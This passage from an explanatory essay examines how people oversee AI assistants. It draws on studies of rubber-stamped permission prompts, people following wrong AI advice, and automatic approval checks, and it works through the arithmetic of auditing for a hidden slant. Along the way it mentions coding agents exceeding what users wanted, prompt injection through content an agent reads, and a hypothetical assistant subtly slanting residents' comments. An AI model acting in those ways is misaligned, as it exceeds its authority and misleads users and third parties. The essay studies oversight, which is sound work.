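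This is fairly direct evidence that people approve prompts without reading them closely, but people probably refuse more often in ordinary work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Part of the drop from 17% to 5% may come from differences between testers, because each person saw only one dangerous command, and people who click through prompts quickly may reach their 50th prompt sooner.

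Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claim, that the automatic check stops attacks hidden in the content an agent reads.

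### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. While 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

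People who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

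Many developers may have too much code to read. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

The sample was not representative, and the researchers excluded 251 responses that people completed suspiciously fast. This was sensible because many may have been careless or fake, but it may also have removed some real developers who rush through things, including permission prompts.

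*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time. These answers suggest more care than Anthropic's testers showed, though people may overestimate how carefully they read.

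### Following wrong answers

People also accept wrong answers from AI when they have time to think about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor and could change their answers. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, that answer was always right for some people, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest.

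In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, the advisor disagreed with each student about a question the student had been unsure of. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, but also 61% of those it had misled four times in a row.

Without feedback, people couldn't tell the good advisor from the bad one. Across the experiments, the advisor that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. People with the reliable advisor rejected correct advice 62% of the time, so too little trust was also a problem.

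These figures probably overstate how often people follow an ordinary assistant's mistakes, because the researchers instructed the advisor to be as persuasive as possible. But the results on feedback are worrying for political writing, where people may never find out whether a suggested argument was right.

Small financial stakes make people slightly less likely to accept wrong AI advice. In the experiments on film questions described earlier, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for correct answers and took money away for wrong ones. When misleading AI advice appeared automatically, the stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions people declined to answer from 1% to 7%. By comparison, people without AI declined more than a third of the time. The sums were tiny, at 10 cents per question in one experiment, so people may check much more carefully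 when their job is at risk.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave found that those who trusted AI more showed more cognitive surrender.

### The arithmetic of skimming

Suppose a user reads a share r of an assistant's outputs, and spots a fault with probability d when she reads an output that has one. She catches a fault with probability rd, so it passes with probability

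1 − rd.

If she reads half of the outputs (r = 0.5) and notices 60% of the faults in them (d = 0.6), 70% of all faults get through, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If she read everything, 40% would still get through.

In Anthropic's test, rd (the share of dangerous commands that testers read, multiplied by the share of those they recognized as dangerous) was 0.136. Testers therefore read about 15% of the dangerous commands if they recognized 90% of those they read, or about 23% if they recognized 60%. The 15% is probably closer, because a professional should easily recognize a clearly dangerous command.

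The formula assumes that the user is as likely to read a faulty output as a sound one. But people check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Suppose a fifth of outputs look risky, and the user reads 90% of those and 40% of the rest, so she still reads half of all outputs. If d, her chance of catching a fault in an output she reads, is 0.6 for both kinds, she misses 46% of faults in outputs that look risky and 76% in those that look ordinary. Her habits protect her better against a command that deletes files than against a misleading sentence in an ordinary paragraph.

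### When skimming is reasonable

Reading takes time, so it can be sensible to let some faults pass. If 1% of outputs are faulty and the user spots 60% of the faults in what she reads, reading one more output gives her a 0.6% chance of catching a fault. If this takes 30 seconds, it is worth her time only if catching a fault would save her more than 30 / 0.006 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. By this calculation, she should skim changes that she can easily undo and carefully read a command that could delete a customer database.

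People can delegate details to an assistant without giving up control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert, each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

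Users rated intermediate or higher achieved verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. However, an AI model rated users' expertise from the same sessions, so a user may have seemed more expert because the session was going well.

Checking too much can also do harm. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that relying too little on AI can be as harmful as relying on it too much. Someone who insists on doing everything herself may make more mistakes than the assistant would have.

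But the 83-minute calculation includes only the user's own losses. If her comment on the street closure misleads her neighbours, most of the harm falls on them, so she has little reason to spend more time checking it.

### A slant too small to see in one text

A careful reader can spot a dangerous command but may not notice a small, consistent slant. Suppose an assistant makes residents' comments on the street closure more critical by 0.2 standard deviations on average. Each comment may still be true, sensible and acceptable to the person who posts it, so a resident could read every word (r = 1) and have almost no chance of noticing the slant.

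If the comments' positions follow a bell curve, about 42% of comments written with the neutral assistant would be more critical than the average comment written with the slanted one. Someone guessing from a single comment which assistant was used would be right at most 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To detect the slant, an auditor has to compare many texts. The usual formula for the number needed in each of two groups is

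n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

In this formula, d is the effect size, not the chance of spotting a fault. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.2, n is 392, so the auditor needs about 390 texts written with the assistant and 390 without it.

A resident who wrote five assisted texts a week would need a year and a half to produce 390, all of which would have to be about the same question. An auditor could instead collect one text each from hundreds of users. Collecting several texts per person would require more texts in total, because one person's texts tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.3 and each person supplies ten, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many texts, or about 1,450 per group.

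Auditing an editing tool is easier, because the auditor can compare each draft with its edited version. If the positions before and after editing have a correlation of 0.8, about 80 drafts are enough. The auditor should test each topic separately, since a tool could lean left on one topic and right on another without changing the overall average.

Audits of averages can't replace users' own checks, because they would miss a rare edit that reverses one writer's meaning, like the edit to the essay on self-driving cars.

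### Remedies and their costs

Software companies have mostly responded by asking users for approval less often. In the OpenAI example, automatic review reduced 720 prompts to three. Cursor has a similar feature, and Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of the chats that use it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the testers did.

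Users never see the dangerous actions that an automatic check misses. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's check missed 17%. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backward for people who carefully approved every action. The decline during the testers' sessions suggests that people might read prompts properly when they see only a few, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the number of prompts at random.

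Better timing could also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Letting users set rules in advance seems less promising. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules people wrote blocked fewer unauthorized actions than approving each action or using an automatic reviewer did. People had often chosen "ask" as their rule, which postponed the decision.

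Showing people exactly what has changed might make checking easier. Wu and colleagues found that, for four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to give approval without close review. But these developers may simply be more careful.

Giving people more information alongside AI advice can make them more likely to follow it without improving their judgment. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, the AI advice was wrong a quarter of the time. With one display, people followed 68% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With a richer display, they followed 77% and 65%. The gap stayed at about 12 or 13 points, so people mainly became more willing to agree. Showing writers alternative suggestions could have the same effect.

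A team that can't read everything could closely review a random sample. If an assistant produces 200 outputs, ten of them faulty, and the team reads 20, it has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one faulty output, but on average it will miss nine of the ten. Sampling therefore works best for faults that people can correct later. It also requires records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

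Of these remedies, only outside audits could reliably detect a small slant, and they take none of the user's time. But auditors need access to texts that users may consider private. When the assistant writes from scratch, auditors also have no user draft to compare its text with, so they would have to ask people similar to the users to write about the same question without help.
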